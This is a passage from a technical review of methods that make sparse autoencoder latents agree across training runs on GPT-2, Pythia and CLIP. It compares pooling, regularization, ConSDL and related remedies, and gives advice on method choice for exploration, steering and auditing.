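On GPT-2, the share of unstable latents fell quickly as the number of source runs grew, and a modest number of runs was enough. Explained variance stayed close to that of a standard TopK SAE. A dictionary built from the least recurrent latents did much worse, and was also worse than an SAE trained from a random start on the same 2 million tokens.

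Results on SAEBench measures were also close:

| Measure | Standard TopK | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), 20 latents | 0.107 | 0.090 |

Only the gain in interpretation is convincingly larger than the evaluation noise Chanin measured on a different SAE. The small losses on SCR and TPP could easily be due to chance.

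Pooling also has a built-in advantage on the stability measure, because it selects atoms for recurrence across runs, which is what the measure counts. The gain is still real, since a latent that recurs in many ordinary runs will probably recur in the next one. But this doesn't show that two pooled dictionaries would agree with each other. A stricter test would build two pools from separate sets of runs and compare them after the brief training, since that training moved some atoms towards less recurrent directions.

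The source runs were also trained on the same data in the same order. A pool meant for other teams should also include runs trained on different data, or it may contain latents that recur only because the runs shared a sample.

The method needs several training runs, but they can share one pass through the language model, and the result is an ordinary SAE. By the timings above, ten TopK runs take about as long as one ConSDL run, and the pooled SAE computes codes far faster afterwards. Gerasimov and colleagues say that pooling avoids the trade-off between stability and explained variance in this one construction. They don't claim that a single training run could do the same.

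### Other ways to increase agreement

**Weight regularization**, as Jedryszek and Crook tested it, penalizes squared weights. They kept every atom at length 1, so the penalty shrinks only the detecting vectors. Latents that contribute little to reconstruction then tend to disappear. On Pythia-70M, the large gain in strictly shared live latents came with the loss of about 90% of the dictionary.

The unpenalized SAEs were an unusually weak baseline. Their live atoms had an average nearest-neighbour similarity of at most 0.32, far below what other studies found on Pythia. The paper also has no control with a smaller dictionary. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from reaching a suitable size. If so, training an SAE with 1,700 latents might work as well.

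In a steering test, they sampled 300 live latents from each SAE, added each latent's atom to the model's activations while it generated text, and had GPT-5.1 judge whether the text had moved towards the latent's described concept. The success rate was 6.3% without the penalty and 13.0% with it.

These rates cover only latents with a valid description. All 300 latents of the unpenalized SAE had one, but only 185 of the penalized SAE's did. If none of the other 115 could have steered the text towards an identifiable concept, the penalized SAE's rate would be 72 successes in 900 attempts, or 8.0%, which is too close to 6.3% to rule out chance. The test therefore supports choosing describable latents from a regularized SAE, but it doesn't show that a typical latent steers better.

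**Whitening the loss** gives more weight to errors in directions where activations vary little. Gerasimov and colleagues tried this because unstable latents might lie in directions that the usual loss neglects. Stronger weighting reduced instability, but explained variance dropped substantially.

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) introduced **ordered latents**. Gerasimov and colleagues say the method trains increasingly long initial sections of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation, which keeps latents from swapping positions freely and improves consistency. A Hungarian score ignores order, so any gain in it must come from changing which atoms are learned. Nested training doesn't guarantee higher agreement. Matryoshka SAEs, which also use nested sections, had the lowest atom agreement (0.271) of the seven methods Choi and colleagues compared on CLIP.

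**Ensembling** also combines independently started SAEs. In the simplest version in Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), the combined dictionary contains every latent from every run. This keeps latents that only one run found, but ten runs produce ten times as many latents, many of them duplicates. Pooling starts the same way, then removes duplicates and reduces the dictionary to its original size.

In **parallel training with a similarity penalty**, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) train SAEs side by side and add a loss term that penalizes them for learning different latents. Training two SAEs this way doubles the training compute, according to *Aligned Training*. Agreement within the pair isn't evidence of stability, because the two SAEs were trained to agree. A fair test compares SAEs from two separately trained pairs.

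### Comparing the results

The table compares each remedy with a TopK SAE from the same study. The rows do not rank the remedies, because the studies used different models, dictionary sizes and measures.

| Remedy | Model and latents | Agreement between runs, TopK → remedy | Quality, diversity and compute | Different starting atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned training | Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 | Nearest-neighbour distance is lower, but the paper gives no values | Better reconstruction, almost no dead latents, slightly worse SCR at low L0, little extra compute | Not stated |
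| AbsTopK | Pythia-160M, 4,096 | Hungarian, signs ignored: 0.813 → 0.873 | Squared error 0.166 → 0.177 | Yes |
| iSAE | Pythia-160M, 4,096 | Hungarian, signs ignored: 0.813 → 0.858 | Squared error 0.166 → 0.179 | Yes |
| iSAE-ME | Pythia-160M, 4,096 | Hungarian, signs ignored: 0.813 → 0.797 | Squared error 0.166 → 0.148, up to 25% more training time | Yes |
| ConSDL | CLIP, 12,288 | Hungarian: 0.558 → 0.780 | Similar reconstruction, few duplicates, about 10 times the training time | Yes |
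| Pooling | GPT-2, 16,384 | Smaller share of unstable latents | Similar explained variance, several training runs | Yes, for the source runs |
| Weight regularization | Pythia-70M, 16,384 | Strictly shared live latents: under 2% → about 35% | About 90% of latents die | Different seeds, details not stated |

Ranking the methods across studies would be misleading because TopK scores 0.813 in one study and 0.558 in another. That difference is larger than any remedy makes in the table's Hungarian scores.

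Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL and iSAE in the same setup. On CLIP, ConSDL scored 0.780 for atoms and 0.744 for codes, and iSAE scored 0.683 and 0.588. The result favours ConSDL, but Choi and colleagues developed it and chose its settings partly by atom agreement. They left out the archetypal SAE because they couldn't get stable results with it. Gerasimov and colleagues also excluded it after failing to get competitive reconstruction on text.

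### Choosing by purpose

**Exploring for new concepts.** For someone looking for unknown concepts, missing one is worse than reading a few useless latents. The best starting point is therefore the full deduplicated pool from several runs, before selecting the most recurrent latents. That selection saves space by dropping rare latents, which may be the interesting ones. Counting matches is still useful for deciding which latents to read first.

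Aligned training is a sensible choice for the source runs because it keeps more latents alive with almost no downside, though nobody appears to have tested the combination. If the model is small enough, ConSDL is worth trying too, since it found several specific concepts where an L1 SAE had one general latent. Weight regularization is a poor fit because it removes most of the dictionary.

A pooled SAE works well as a published dictionary because it gives other people atoms that are likely to recur, an encoder that takes little compute to run and labels that stay valid. About ten source runs, with different starting weights and data samples, are enough to estimate roughly how likely each latent is to reappear. These estimates should come from the final atoms, after the brief training, and from runs that weren't in the pool.

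ConSDL is the better option if users will train their own dictionaries and expect their codes to match the published ones. In that case, the release has to include the search settings as well as the atoms, because a different λ can activate different latents. If users only need to apply the dictionary, one fixed set of weights gives everyone identical results, so reconstruction and interpretability should matter more than stability.

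To steer a model, a team adds an atom to the activations, so the team needs to know what that particular atom does. Agreement between runs helps with replicating the result elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the atom works. The steering test above had low success rates with and without regularization. A practical approach is to train an ordinary or aligned SAE, pick promising latents by their descriptions, and test each on new prompts for both the intended effect and side effects.

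ConSDL's slow coding matters less for steering, because adding a fixed atom doesn't require computing a code. With iSAE, both directions of an atom need testing, since a negative code may stand for a different concept. If a steering vector has to keep working after retraining, the team should repeat the test with the matching atom from another run.

To show that a model represents something, such as a user's nationality, an auditor should find a latent that recurs in runs with different starting atoms and data, and check that its description predicts its activity on new inputs. Both ConSDL and ordinary TopK runs can supply this evidence, but runs that share starting atoms can't, and neither can SAEs trained with a similarity penalty to make them agree.

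It is much harder to support a finding that a concept is absent. A method may miss the same concept in every run, and high agreement would then make the omission look reliable. Selecting only recurrent latents or shrinking the dictionary increases this risk. An auditor should therefore search the union of several unfiltered dictionaries, preferably from more than one method, and include inputs where the concept should appear. Training a classifier for the concept directly on the activations also helps. If the classifier succeeds where no latent does, the activations contain information that the dictionaries failed to capture.
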